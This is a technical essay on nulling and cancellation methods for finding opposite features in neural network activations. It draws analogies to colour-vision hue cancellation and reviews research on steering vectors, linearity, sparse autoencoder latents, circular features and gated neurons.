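Cold is the obvious candidate for cancelling hot, but suppose the researcher also tries sentences about snow. Snow is cold, but it also brings in whiteness, winter and skiing. Let the direction s = (0.8, −0.6, 0) stand for these associations. It has length one and is perpendicular to both the temperature direction and the topic. A snow sentence might then have the activation

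snow = m − w + 4s + t = (6.6, −2.2, 2).

Its temperature reading is −1, the same as the cold sentence's. One part hot to three parts snow therefore also nulls temperature:

(hot + 3 × snow) / 4 = (6.4, −0.8, 2) = m + 3s + t.

| Candidate | Parts per part of hot | Temperature reading | Residue measured from m | Residue measured from neutral text on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 3 | 0 | t, length 2 | None |
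| Snow | 3 | 0 | 3s + t, length 3.6 | 3s, length 3 |

The residue shows that adding snow removes heat but introduces winter, so snow is a worse opposite of hot than cold is. A researcher couldn't tell this from the readings and the amounts alone, because they are identical for snow and cold.

Almost any vector can null a reading if the researcher adds enough of it. If a candidate of length one has a cosine similarity of −c with w, cancelling a reading of r takes r/c units and leaves a residue of length r√(1 − c²)/c. For the hot sentence, with a reading of 3, this gives:

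| Cosine similarity of the candidate with w | Units needed | Length of the residue it adds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| −0.5 | 6 | 5.2 |
| −0.1 | 30 | 29.8 |
| −0.02 | 150 | 150 |

A random direction in a space with 2,500 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about ±0.02 with w. About half of all random directions can therefore cancel "hot", and the rest can if their signs are reversed, but they replace it with a vector about fifty times as large.

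Whether a residue is small enough depends on how much ordinary neutral text varies. If neutral sentences on one topic usually lie about 0.5 from their average, a residue of 3 is well outside that range. The residue's dot products with directions for pleasantness, formality or topic can show what the candidate contains besides coldness, and the researcher can then write better sentences.

### Human-like curves from a network that does nothing

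Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, repeated hue cancellation with an artificial network in place of the human observer. The network received a test light of one wavelength and a grey reference. An algorithm then adjusted the energy of four cancelling lights, at 475, 500, 580 and 700 nanometres, to bring the network's response to the mixture as close as possible to its response to grey. In symbols, it minimised

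‖R′(grey) − R′(test light + sum of amount × cancelling light)‖,

where R′ is the network's representation of a colour. Light can't have negative energy, so a negative amount meant adding that cancelling light to the grey instead.

The group had already seen human-like curves from networks whose representation of colour was clearly not human. Either the networks had learned opponent colours from their tasks, or the experiment itself was producing the curves. To find out which, they used the identity function, whose output is its input, in place of a network. They gave it colours in three codes: the red, green and blue values of a digital image, the signals of the eye's three types of cone, and a code that already had red–green and yellow–blue channels. All three codes produced opponent curves much like those Jameson and Hurvich had measured in people, although only the third had opponent channels.

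The choice of lights mattered far more. The preprint *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* describes a search through other sets of cancelling lights, with 50 test wavelengths for each set. The lights from the 1955 experiment gave the most human-like curves, or very nearly the most, and the curves became less human-like as the lights differed more from these. The lights at 475 and 580 nanometres are approximately complementary, meaning they mix to grey. Adjusting them moves a colour along a line from blue to yellow, regardless of how the network then processes it.

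### Why the candidates can determine the answer

Finding the amounts that cancel a colour is a change of basis: it describes the colour by how much of each cancelling light it takes, instead of by its original three numbers. Let x be the test colour, g the grey and c₁, c₂ and so on the cancelling lights. A perfect match requires

x + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … = g.

If the network multiplies every colour by an invertible matrix A, the condition becomes

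A(x + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) = Ag.

Multiplying both sides by A⁻¹ gives the first equation again, so the same amounts solve both equations, and every network of this kind gives the same curves. This argument doesn't quite cover the digital colour code, because it is slightly nonlinear, but its curves were similar.

The amount of each candidate needed to return an activation to neutral depends on which other candidates are available. Suppose a sentence's activation differs from neutral by 2w + s. With −w and −s as candidates, it takes two units of −w and one of −s to return to neutral. With −w and −w − s, it takes one unit of each. The amount of −w halves, even though the sentence and network are the same, because the second candidate also removes one unit of w.

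This seems to contradict *Opponent-process additivity—I* (Larimer, Krantz and Cicerone, 1974), which explains that if balanced colours follow two simple rules for scaling and mixing, the choice of cancelling light affects only the scale of the curve, not its shape. The results differ because Larimer and colleagues' observers stopped when a colour looked neither reddish nor greenish, even if it still looked yellow or blue. The identity network had no such judgement to make, so it had to match grey in every respect.

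Both stopping rules can be used with a language model, and they fail in different ways. A hot sentence might have a temperature reading of 3 and a warm one a reading of 1.5. If the researcher stops when the reading is zero, cancelling takes 3 units of −w for the hot sentence and 1.5 for the warm one. With a candidate whose dot product with w is only −0.5, it takes 6 and 3 units. The hot sentence needs twice as much as the warm one in both cases, so comparing amounts across sentences can't identify the better opposite.

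Matching the whole reference activation penalises a bad candidate. For example, the vector from neutral text on the same topic to the snow sentence is −w + 4s. Adding 0.18 units of it brings the hot sentence as close to neutral as this vector can, but the distance only falls from 3 to 2.9. Adding 3 units of cold gives a perfect match. With several candidates, however, the amount of each again depends on the others, as in the example with −w and −w − s. A sensible combination is to test one candidate at a time, stop when the reading is zero, and then measure the full distance from the reference.

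The identity network also suggests a control for experiments on language models, which is to repeat the nulls on the word vectors that enter the first layer, or on word counts. If the candidates rank in the same order as they did with the network's activations, that order may reflect the texts' vocabulary rather than anything the network computed.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues argue that the classical curves from the original experiment don't show how the brain represents colour after the eye's receptors have responded. They accept that the brain uses opponent signals, and consider direct recordings from cells the strongest evidence for them. Their result leaves open what a human observer's sense of "neither reddish nor greenish" might add, because the identity network had no equivalent of it. In a language model, the temperature reading corresponds to that sense, and the researcher has to establish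 separately that it measures temperature.

### Finding what the network uses as an inhibitor

The candidates so far come from the researcher's vocabulary, but researchers can also look for what lowers a feature's reading inside the network. Hamblin and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*. Their example is a feature that responds to bananas. A duck's bill is also yellow and curved, so the network may need negative weights to stop the banana feature from responding to it.

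To measure these opposing influences, they estimate how much each entry of an earlier layer's activation contributes to the feature:

contribution of entry i = (∂f/∂hᵢ) × hᵢ,

where f is the feature's reading and ∂f/∂hᵢ is how quickly it changes with that entry. The positive contributions add up to E⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to E⁻, so f is approximately E⁺ − E⁻. Blank patches of colour had almost no effect of either kind on a unit that detects curves. A maximally tense image has a large E⁺ and a large E⁻, and the two nearly cancel. Hamblin and colleagues picked images with the largest total contributions whose reading was just below zero. A reading near zero can therefore mean that a feature is absent or that strong influences have cancelled.

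Some tense images contained an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In others, both effects came from the same spot, which made those images harder to interpret. The curve detector's strongest inhibitors were curves with the opposite orientation, which is the kind of opposite that nulling is meant to find.

Looking for the inputs with the lowest reading is less reliable. In the first layer of the classifier InceptionV1, the most inhibiting images looked like the most exciting ones with their colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In late layers, the pairing seemed arbitrary. People could learn to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones in the first layer but not in later ones. Part of the reason is that ReLU turns every negative reading into zero. The next layer receives the same input whether the reading is −10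 or −1, so training doesn't push the network to make −10 more meaningful.

A better candidate for nulling is whatever holds the reading down when the feature's usual causes are also present. However, because of superposition, inputs unrelated to the chosen feature can produce positive interference that negative weights then cancel. An image where this happens looks like a tense image but contains neither the feature nor its opposite. Showing the two suspected influences separately would help to rule this out, since one should raise the reading and the other should lower it.

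### Mixing two opposed personas

In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) came closer to the full procedure with an experiment on a language model. They built one steering vector from film passages in the style of Steven Spielberg, which they treated as optimistic, and another from passages in the darker style of Martin Scorsese. Each vector was the average activation over 100 passages in that style minus the average over a shared set of 100 neutral passages. They scaled both vectors to length one, mixed them in five proportions, and added each mixture to layers 20–38 of a 40-layer model while it wrote short scenes. A classifier rated the scenes' moral tone from −1 (dark) to 1 (optimistic).

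Steering only layer 28 with the Scorsese vector changed the rating by −0.50, and with the Spielberg vector by 0.47. These effects were almost equal and opposite, but the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.29, far from the −1 of exact opposites. Both vectors probably contained whatever distinguishes these films from other stories, because the neutral passages came from many genres and wouldn't have cancelled it.

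The cosine similarity of 0.29 determines how much remains when the two vectors are mixed equally. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity ρ, half their sum has length √((1 + ρ)/2) and is perpendicular to half their difference, which has length √((1 − ρ)/2). Exact opposites would cancel completely, but here an equal mixture cancels only the part specific to each director, which has length 0.60, and leaves the part the vectors share, which has length 0.80.

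At the highest strength, equal mixtures and those with a quarter Scorsese produced much more predictable text than either vector alone. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly the unsteered model predicts a text, was 8–9, compared with about 28 for Spielberg and 20 for Scorsese. Sahoo and Shenk explain this with the same length of 0.80, since a shorter vector disturbs the model less. The two personas don't have to interact to produce this result.

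The ratings of the mixtures were much less orderly than the geometry. At a strength of 1, the darkest rating, about −0.38, came from a mixture that was only a quarter Scorsese, while pure Scorsese scored about 0. If the effects had added up, pure Scorsese should have been darkest. The ratings varied widely between scenes, and Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the classifier penalised morally incoherent text. They also conclude that the Spielberg vector dominates, because a second classifier detected Spielberg's style in nearly every mixture. But that classifier gave Spielberg a probability of 0.49 even when they added only the Scorsese vector, so it may be biased towards Spielberg on generated text.

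At a strength of 1.5, all five mixtures had ratings near zero with almost no variation. Sahoo and Shenk attribute this to text so degraded that the classifier had nothing to rate, but it could be mistaken for five perfect nulls. Varying the proportions around the supposed balance distinguishes a true null from degraded text. With a true null, the rating becomes positive with slightly less of the opponent and negative with slightly more, whereas with degraded text it stays at zero on both sides.

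### Whether balanced mixtures stay balanced

Nulling assumes that contributions add linearly. Colour scientists turned this assumption into two rules, which Larimer and colleagues tested. Under the scaling rule, a balanced colour stays balanced when it gets brighter or dimmer. Under the mixing rule, adding two balanced colours gives a balanced colour, and adding a balanced colour to an unbalanced one never balances it. Both rules hold exactly when there is a linear function of the colour that is zero for all balanced colours and only for balanced colours.

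Larimer and colleagues tested red–green balance with five observers. To test scaling, they found the yellow and blue wavelengths that looked neither reddish nor greenish, then changed the brightness by a factor of 10 to 100. Only one observer's yellow and another's blue shifted reliably, and both shifts were under 5 nanometres. To test mixing, they combined yellowish and bluish lights in several proportions. Mixtures of balanced yellow and balanced blue stayed balanced. If the yellow was slightly greenish, the blue had to be slightly reddish for the mixture to balance, by about the amount expected if red–green balance is linear. *Linear and nonlinear opponent color coding* (1975) confirmed this linearity with another five subjects.

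Bauml (1993), in *A ratio principle for a red/green and a yellow/blue channel?*, summarises earlier experiments in which yellow–blue balance clearly violated both of these rules. Even red–green balance depends on what the observer has just been looking at. According to *Opponent-process additivity—III Effect of moderate chromatic adaptation*, it remained nearly additive after exposure to blue or green light but changed with brightness after exposure to bright yellow light.

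Chichilnisky and Wandell found failures of linearity with moderate colours on lit backgrounds, where a linear account had a better chance. If balance were linear, the colours that look neither red nor green would lie on a plane in the three-dimensional space of cone signals. For two of their three observers, the red–green surface was clearly bent. In one case, a mixture of two balanced colours was more than 12 standard deviations from the measured balance, so the observer would have called it red every time. The third observer's surfaces were nearly flat. Balanced colours did seem to stay balanced when the experimenters scaled each colour's difference from a neutral point, although the data were inconclusive. Passing a scaling test therefore doesn't show that a null will also hold under mixing.

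An imprecise observer can also make a linear system look nonlinear. Larimer and colleagues describe how strong blueness hides faint redness, so a beginner may be unsure about every wavelength from 460 to 485 nanometres. The middle of that range is about 472, but after practice the observer might settle on 478. Light at 472 is slightly red, and adding yellow makes the redness visible, so the system appears nonlinear. A weak probe could cause the same problem in a network if its readings are unclear over a wide range and the researcher takes the middle as zero.

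The equivalent tests for a language model are informative when the reading comes from a later layer or from the text the model writes. If the researcher mixes activations and takes the reading at the same layer, both rules hold automatically, because the reading is a dot product.

| Test | What should happen if effects add up |
|---|---|
| Scaling | If one hot vector and one cold vector leave the output's temperature unchanged, two of each should too |
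| Mixing | If cold balances hot and snow balances hot, adding both pairs at once should also balance |
| Changing the candidate | If a hot sentence takes twice as much cold as a warm one, it should also take twice as much snow |

Two vectors that cancel can stop cancelling when both are scaled up by the same factor. Suppose each unit of the hot vector raises the output temperature by 1, but the effect stops growing at 2 units, while each unit of the cold vector always lowers the temperature by 1. One unit of each cancels out, but three units of each give 2 − 3 = −1, so the output is cold.

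### One vector, four tasks

The most direct evidence against additivity in language models comes from *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026). Hewitt tested both parts of Chris Olah's definition of linear representation, addition and intensity. These closely match the mixing and scaling rules of colour vision.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single steering vector that, at each of four strengths, steered the model towards a different task and not the other three. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third one. Both experiments used common language models and ordinary steering goals.

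This is a serious problem for a null that relies on the model's output. Suppose a cold vector lowers the temperature of a text at 3 units and makes the model write about train timetables at 6. The temperature reading at 6 units might well be zero because the topic had changed, even though the cold vector hadn't cancelled the heat. Adding the "hot" and "cold" vectors together could also produce a third behaviour, even if each worked as expected alone.

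The main objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these properties, so the experiments show that such vectors exist but not how common they are. A difference of means from matched hot and cold sentences might behave much better. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that averages in such a high-dimensional space are strange too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means. The claim that one kind of vector is more natural needs a precise definition of the difference.

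A vector that steers well may not represent one of the model's own features, because it could work through a route that ordinary text never uses. But Hewitt is right that a difference of means isn't guaranteed to be linear. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and that others may behave linearly in some contexts. Researchers have to test whether a particular pair of opposites behaves linearly.

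### Using a null within a limited range

Hewitt's results don't affect comparisons within one layer. If cold sentences cancel hot ones at layer 16 and leave almost no residue, their activations lie on opposite sides of the neutral activation, whatever later layers do with them. Ranking cold above snow by residue is also still valid, provided that the researcher measures distances the same way for both.

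Claims about the model's behaviour need to be tested at each strength that matters. It is sensible to start with small amounts, because a smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough range. Averages of real activations are also safer than large added vectors, because the reading for an average stays between the readings for the texts averaged, though an average can still be unlike the activation of any real text. The researcher can then halve and double the amounts and note where the features stop cancelling. If one part hot to three parts cold cancels up to a strength of 2 but not at 4, the ratio is still a valid measurement up to 2.

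## Telling one two-sided axis from two separate features

A mixture of hot and cold text can bring the temperature reading to zero for two reasons. If the network represents temperature on a single two-sided axis, the cold cancels the heat. If it has separate features for hot and cold, both can still be active, and the reading is zero only because it subtracts one from the other.

### When zero means both

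Suppose the hot feature has the direction (1, 0), the cold feature has the direction (0, 1), and neutral text lies at (0, 0). An equal mix of a hot sentence at (3, 0) and a cold one at (0, 3) lies at (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting the cold sentence from the hot one gives the direction (0.71, −0.71), and the mix's projection onto that direction is zero.

| Input | Hot-minus-cold reading | Hot reading | Cold reading | Distance from neutral |
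|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot sentence | 2.12 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cold sentence | −2.12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal mix | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| Neutral sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If hot and cold are separate features, an equal mix of the two contains both at half strength, but its hot-minus-cold reading is the same as that of neutral text. To distinguish the mix from neutral text, we can measure hot and cold separately, using one direction from neutral to hot and another from neutral to cold. A probe trained to distinguish hot from cold can't replace these two directions, because it puts hot and cold at opposite ends of one line however the network represents them. If the network has a single axis instead, the two directions are opposite and both readings are zero for the mix.

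Another check is how far the mix is from neutral. In the example, the mix is 71% as far from neutral as either sentence, whereas for exact opposites of equal strength the distance would be zero. As with a residue, the researcher should measure the distance from neutral text on the same topic and compare it with the usual spread of neutral text.

Some texts mention both poles without blending them. "The soup was hot and the lemonade was cold" and "The soup and the lemonade were lukewarm" may have the same hot-minus-cold reading at the full stop. If the network has separate features for hot and cold, both readings should be higher for the first sentence than for the second.

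### One axis and a switch

Separate readings still leave an ambiguity. The activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) are also (1.5, 1.5) plus or minus (1.5, −1.5). A network could therefore produce them with one temperature axis and an on-off feature for whether the text mentions temperature at all. Sentences of intermediate temperature can distinguish the two possibilities:

| Sentence | Two features | One axis and a switch |
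|---|---|---|
| Hot | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Warm | (1.5, 0) | (2.25, 0.75) |
| Lukewarm | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Cool | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 2.25) |
| Cold | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| No mention of temperature | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With two features, the sentences lie on two arms that meet at neutral. With an axis and a switch, the sentences that mention temperature lie on one straight line that doesn't pass through (0, 0). The choice of neutral text matters here too, because in the last column hot and cold are exact opposites when measured from lukewarm text but perpendicular when measured from text that doesn't mention temperature.

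*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) formally defines when a two-dimensional feature breaks down into separate features. It does so if some rotation and shift of the plane makes its coordinates statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or if its parts never occur together, like breeds of dog. The two-arm pattern meets the second condition, because the hot reading is zero for every cool or cold sentence.

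Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the least information that the two coordinates share under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest fraction of active inputs that fit in a narrow band around a line. A researcher could calculate both for the plane containing the hot and cold directions.

### The sentiment direction

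The best-known evidence for a single two-sided axis is Tigges and colleagues' work on sentiment, first released in 2023. They took activations for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, split them into two clusters without using the labels, and estimated the sentiment direction from those clusters. In Pythia-2.8b, a linear probe and a method that optimised the direction for changing the model's output both gave nearly the same direction.

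They then applied the direction to ordinary web text and had GPT-4 label samples of the words. Negative words dominated one end, positive words the other, and neutral words the middle. In GPT2-small, the highest and lowest 0.1% of readings matched GPT-4's labels over 90% of the time. The readings also changed with context. In "Don't doubt it", "doubt" is negative in the early layers and becomes positive a few layers later. This kind of reversal occurred in 96–100% of 27 negated examples, depending on how they estimated the direction.

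The model also relied on the direction to classify film reviews. When Tigges and colleagues removed it at every token, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the model had stored some of the sentiment of earlier words at the commas.

Little of this evidence rules out two separate features. In the example where the hot and cold features are perpendicular, the hot-minus-cold direction also has hot text at one end, cold text at the other and neutral text in the middle. Projecting out that direction turns both (3, 0) and (0, 3) into (1.5, 1.5), so a classifier could no longer tell the two points apart.

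Another experiment swapped the component along the sentiment direction between positive and negative reviews. In Pythia-1.4b, the swap reversed the model's preference between positive and negative words in every simple test review, and using two or three dimensions did no better. But if there were two separate features, swapping a single component would also turn (3, 0) into (0, 3). The negation result is better evidence for one axis, because the reading went past neutral to the other side. With two features, negation could have turned off negativity without turning on positivity. To settle the question, a researcher would need to compare the direction from neutral to positive with the direction from neutral to negative.

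### Pairs of opposite latents

Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of evidence because they are trained without labeled opposites. An ordinary SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs one latent with direction w to reconstruct the hot sentence's 3w and another with direction −w to reconstruct the cold sentence's −w. If the network has two-sided axes that matter for reconstruction, some latents should come in antipodal pairs.

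Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = the largest value over all other latents j of cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ).

A latent's antipodality score is near 1 when another latent has almost opposite encoder and decoder directions, because the product of two cosines near −1 is near 1. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, but none were found. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. Density and antipodality were related in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and with two types of SAE.

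SAE training could produce such pairs as an artefact. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned very few dense latents, but this didn't happen when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. This suggests that the dense directions belong to the model's activations. The result doesn't extend to most of the dictionary, since sparser latents tended to have lower scores.

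Some of the pairs have a clear function. One pair's activation closely tracks the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain its next-word prediction is. For other pairs, the meaning of the two ends depends on the text. In one passage, a pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

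Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each end of 11 pairs and had a language model judge which end the new text resembled. The judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when it compared the text with examples from the same passage, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other passages. Each pair might represent an abstract property that the judge couldn't identify, or the model might reuse it for whatever contrast matters in the current text. If the model reuses pairs this way, a candidate that cancels one end in one passage would mean something else in the next.

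### Autoencoders with negative latents

A newer approach lets latents be negative, so one latent can represent both ends. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the activation functions of ordinary SAEs correspond to one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm with an added rule that no strength may be negative. Removing the rule from TopK, which keeps the k largest values, gives AbsTopK:

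AbsTopKₖ(u)ᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise.

Given the values 5, −4, 2 and 1, with k set to 2, TopK keeps 5 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. Zhu and colleagues show a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differ only in that word. This is a single example, and the researchers chose the word pair.

The AbsTopK paper reports better reconstruction than two ordinary SAEs at most sparsity levels across four language models, and better results on seven probing and steering tasks. On Qwen3-4B at layer 18, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 80.6 for a difference of means. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.3 to 75.9, compared with 75.2 for TopK. But making a model safer only requires one end of a latent, so these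 results don't show that the other end represents the opposite feature.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) got a different result for reconstruction in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained several SAEs of each type with different random seeds, and also measured stability by matching directions across runs and averaging the cosine similarities of the matched pairs.

| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Stability, TopK | Stability, AbsTopK |
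|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK reconstructed the real activations 7–8% worse than TopK, although its directions were more stable. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the conflict with the earlier results. Their synthetic data may also help explain it, because every feature in that data was two-sided, with strengths that could be positive or negative. AbsTopK did better on the synthetic data and worse on real activations, as we would expect if many real features have only one side.

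One-sided features could be harder for AbsTopK because its latents have to stay close to zero to be off. Otherwise, a negative value may be large enough in magnitude to be among the k that AbsTopK keeps. A TopK latent can have any negative value and still be off, since TopK never selects negative values. This explanation is untested.

### Opposite directions with unrelated meanings

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) tested whether the two sides of a signed latent have opposite meanings. Each latent in the paper's SAE measures the activation's component along its direction, relative to a learned constant. The latent's output is positive if this measurement is above an upper threshold, negative if it is below a lower one, and zero in between. Because the reference point is learned, a negative output doesn't necessarily mean that the activation is on the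 opposite side of neutral text from a positive one.

If a share p of an ordinary SAE's latents forms exact opposite pairs, a signed SAE needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents. Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to an ordinary gated one with 32,768, at three places in each of two language models. The shares of variance explained by the two SAEs differed by at most 0.025, and at three of the six places the signed SAE matched or beat the larger one at every sparsity level compared. With about 64 latents active per token, the share of latents that were never active was 35–82 percentage points lower in the signed SAE.

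The share of latents that used both signs varied by location, from 3.9% in the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B to 76.7% at the output of one of its MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. Even a high share doesn't establish that many concepts have opposites, because a latent's negative side could represent something unrelated to its positive side.

The researchers audited 150 latents that used both signs to check whether each latent's two sides were opposites. For each latent, two language models described 12 text excerpts from each side, without being told which side was positive, and then classified how the sides were related. Their classifications matched for 135 latents, and in only two of these (1.5%) were the sides coherent opposites. One of the two distinguished concrete, countable nouns from abstract plural ones.

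Judges rated the two sides as unrelated for 64% of the signed latents, about the same as for random pairings of sides from different latents (65%). The figure was 59% for AbsTopK latents and 63% for near-antipodal pairs from an ordinary gated SAE. The judges recognised excerpts from the same side of a latent as related only 75% of the time, and could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the signed latents. They may have missed some opposites, but the similarity to random pairings would be hard to explain if opposites were common.

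Wieciech and colleagues argue that training explains this result. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations with few latents, and it can do this by pairing features that rarely occur together. A network with too few dimensions could benefit from the same arrangement. If texts about tax law never mention volleyball, the network can give the two topics opposite directions with little risk of interference.

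In such a network, the volleyball feature would cancel the tax law feature and might leave almost no residue. A successful null would correctly identify their directions as opposite, but a person would still have to judge whether their meanings are opposite. Signed latents can still work as two-way controls. When Wieciech and colleagues steered with both signs, the effects on the next word were mostly opposite.

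### Good and bad news at different depths

A network can also process a concept's two poles separately. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) studies valence (how good or bad something is) in several open language models. It replaces activations at one layer with those from another input and measures the effect on the output. Negative outcomes depended most on early layers, and positive outcomes on middle to late ones.

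The difference doesn't seem to come from topic, because reversing the valence while keeping the topic fixed reversed the sign of the effect. Adding the good-news direction at the layers the study identified also made neutral prompts more positive.

These results are evidence for separate processing, but the two processes could still write to one axis. Early layers could lower a valence reading for bad news, and later layers could raise it for good news. Nulling at an early layer might then reveal a strong negative pole and hardly any positive one. Comparing the two pole directions at several layers would show whether they become opposite once the network has processed both kinds of news.

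### Features arranged in a circle

Some features form a circle rather than one axis or two separate poles. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For the days in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation, and no narrow band held more than 47.5% of the points. Most other groups of latents were easier to break down by these measures. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also used their circles for date calculations, such as finding which day comes a certain number of days after another.

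If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, January is opposite July. The centre is the average of January and July, of April and October, and of all twelve months. A zero reading is even less informative here than with two features, because April and October both read zero along the line from January to July, although each is a definite month. If the seven days of the week are spaced the same way, no day has an exact opposite, and the point opposite Monday is halfway between Thursday and Friday.

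Emotions seem to have a similar arrangement. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 27 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting the model's activations on neutral text from its activations on text expressing the emotion. They asked the model to rate each emotion for valence and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated, and fitted two axes to the ratings. The emotions formed a rough circle on these axes. At layer 31, their average distance from the centre was about three times the standard deviation of that distance.

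They point out that the ratings already have a circular pattern, so fitting axes to them makes a circular result more likely. Better evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who used principal components and found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81), and the second correlated with arousal (0.66).

If emotions lie on a circle, the opposite of an emotion depends on whether the researcher reverses its valence, its arousal, or both. Anger is unpleasant and agitated. Reversing only its valence leads towards excitement, only its arousal towards sadness, and both towards relief. A contrast between two named emotions can therefore mix the two axes, as the calm–fear vector appeared to do when it produced excited text.

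Steering was also more symmetric for valence than for arousal. On a scale from 1 to 5, it changed valence by +0.75 in one direction and −0.73 in the other, but changed arousal by +0.50 and −0.16. Arousal fell less than it rose even though the unsteered text averaged 3.29, which left more room to lower it than to raise it. Low arousal may be a weak pole in the model, or the scoring model may be less sensitive to it.

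### Absences and one-sided features

Many features are either present or absent. A feature for Hebrew script is on for Hebrew text and off for everything else, and no kind of text is the opposite of Hebrew. The feature's strengths should all lie on one side of neutral, apart from small negative readings caused by interference from other features. Subtracting the Hebrew direction from the activation for neutral text would give an activation that ordinary text may never produce.

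Nelson and colleagues suggest that this may matter when researchers set latents to zero. Zero clearly means "absent" for a TopK latent, but it may be the midpoint of an axis for an AbsTopK latent. On a test that removes an unwanted association by zeroing latents, TopK scored 0.381 and AbsTopK 0.330.

A neuron can also encode the absence of a concept, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define as adding the concept to the input lowering the neuron's activation. This requires a negative weight from something that detects the concept, and another source of activation for it to suppress. For example, a neuron for Irish setters might respond to setter features and have negative weights for the snouts of other breeds.

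To test this in image classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the last layer before classification, pasted a small patch into a corner of each image, and measured the activation again.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From the images that most activate the neuron | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| From the images that least activate the neuron | 0.94 | 0.03 |

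The least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random ones, so the drop depended on their content, not just on the damage to the image. Like the maximally tense images, they show what suppresses a neuron when the things that usually activate it are present.

The feature that inhibits a neuron is often similar to the one that excites it. A neuron that responded to border collies had its lowest activations for parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This makes sense for a classifier, which has to distinguish similar breeds more often than it has to distinguish dogs from cars. By analogy, the strongest inhibitor of "hot" in a language model could be "spicy" rather than "cold", because the model has to rule out "spicy" to interpret the word.

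### Neurons that write with either sign

A neuron in a transformer's MLP layer reads the residual stream and adds a multiple of a fixed output vector back to it. In networks that use ReLU, the multiple can't be negative. Many recent language models, including Llama, use gated neurons instead, which multiply two readings of the activation h:

n = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h).

The neuron adds n times its output vector w. SiLU works as a gate that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Because u · h can have either sign, so can n:

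| g · h | u · h | n | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | A large multiple of w |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | A large multiple of −w |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | A small multiple of w |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | A small multiple of −w |

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts. It does so both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. A researcher who interpreted w would describe the opposite of what the neuron contributes.

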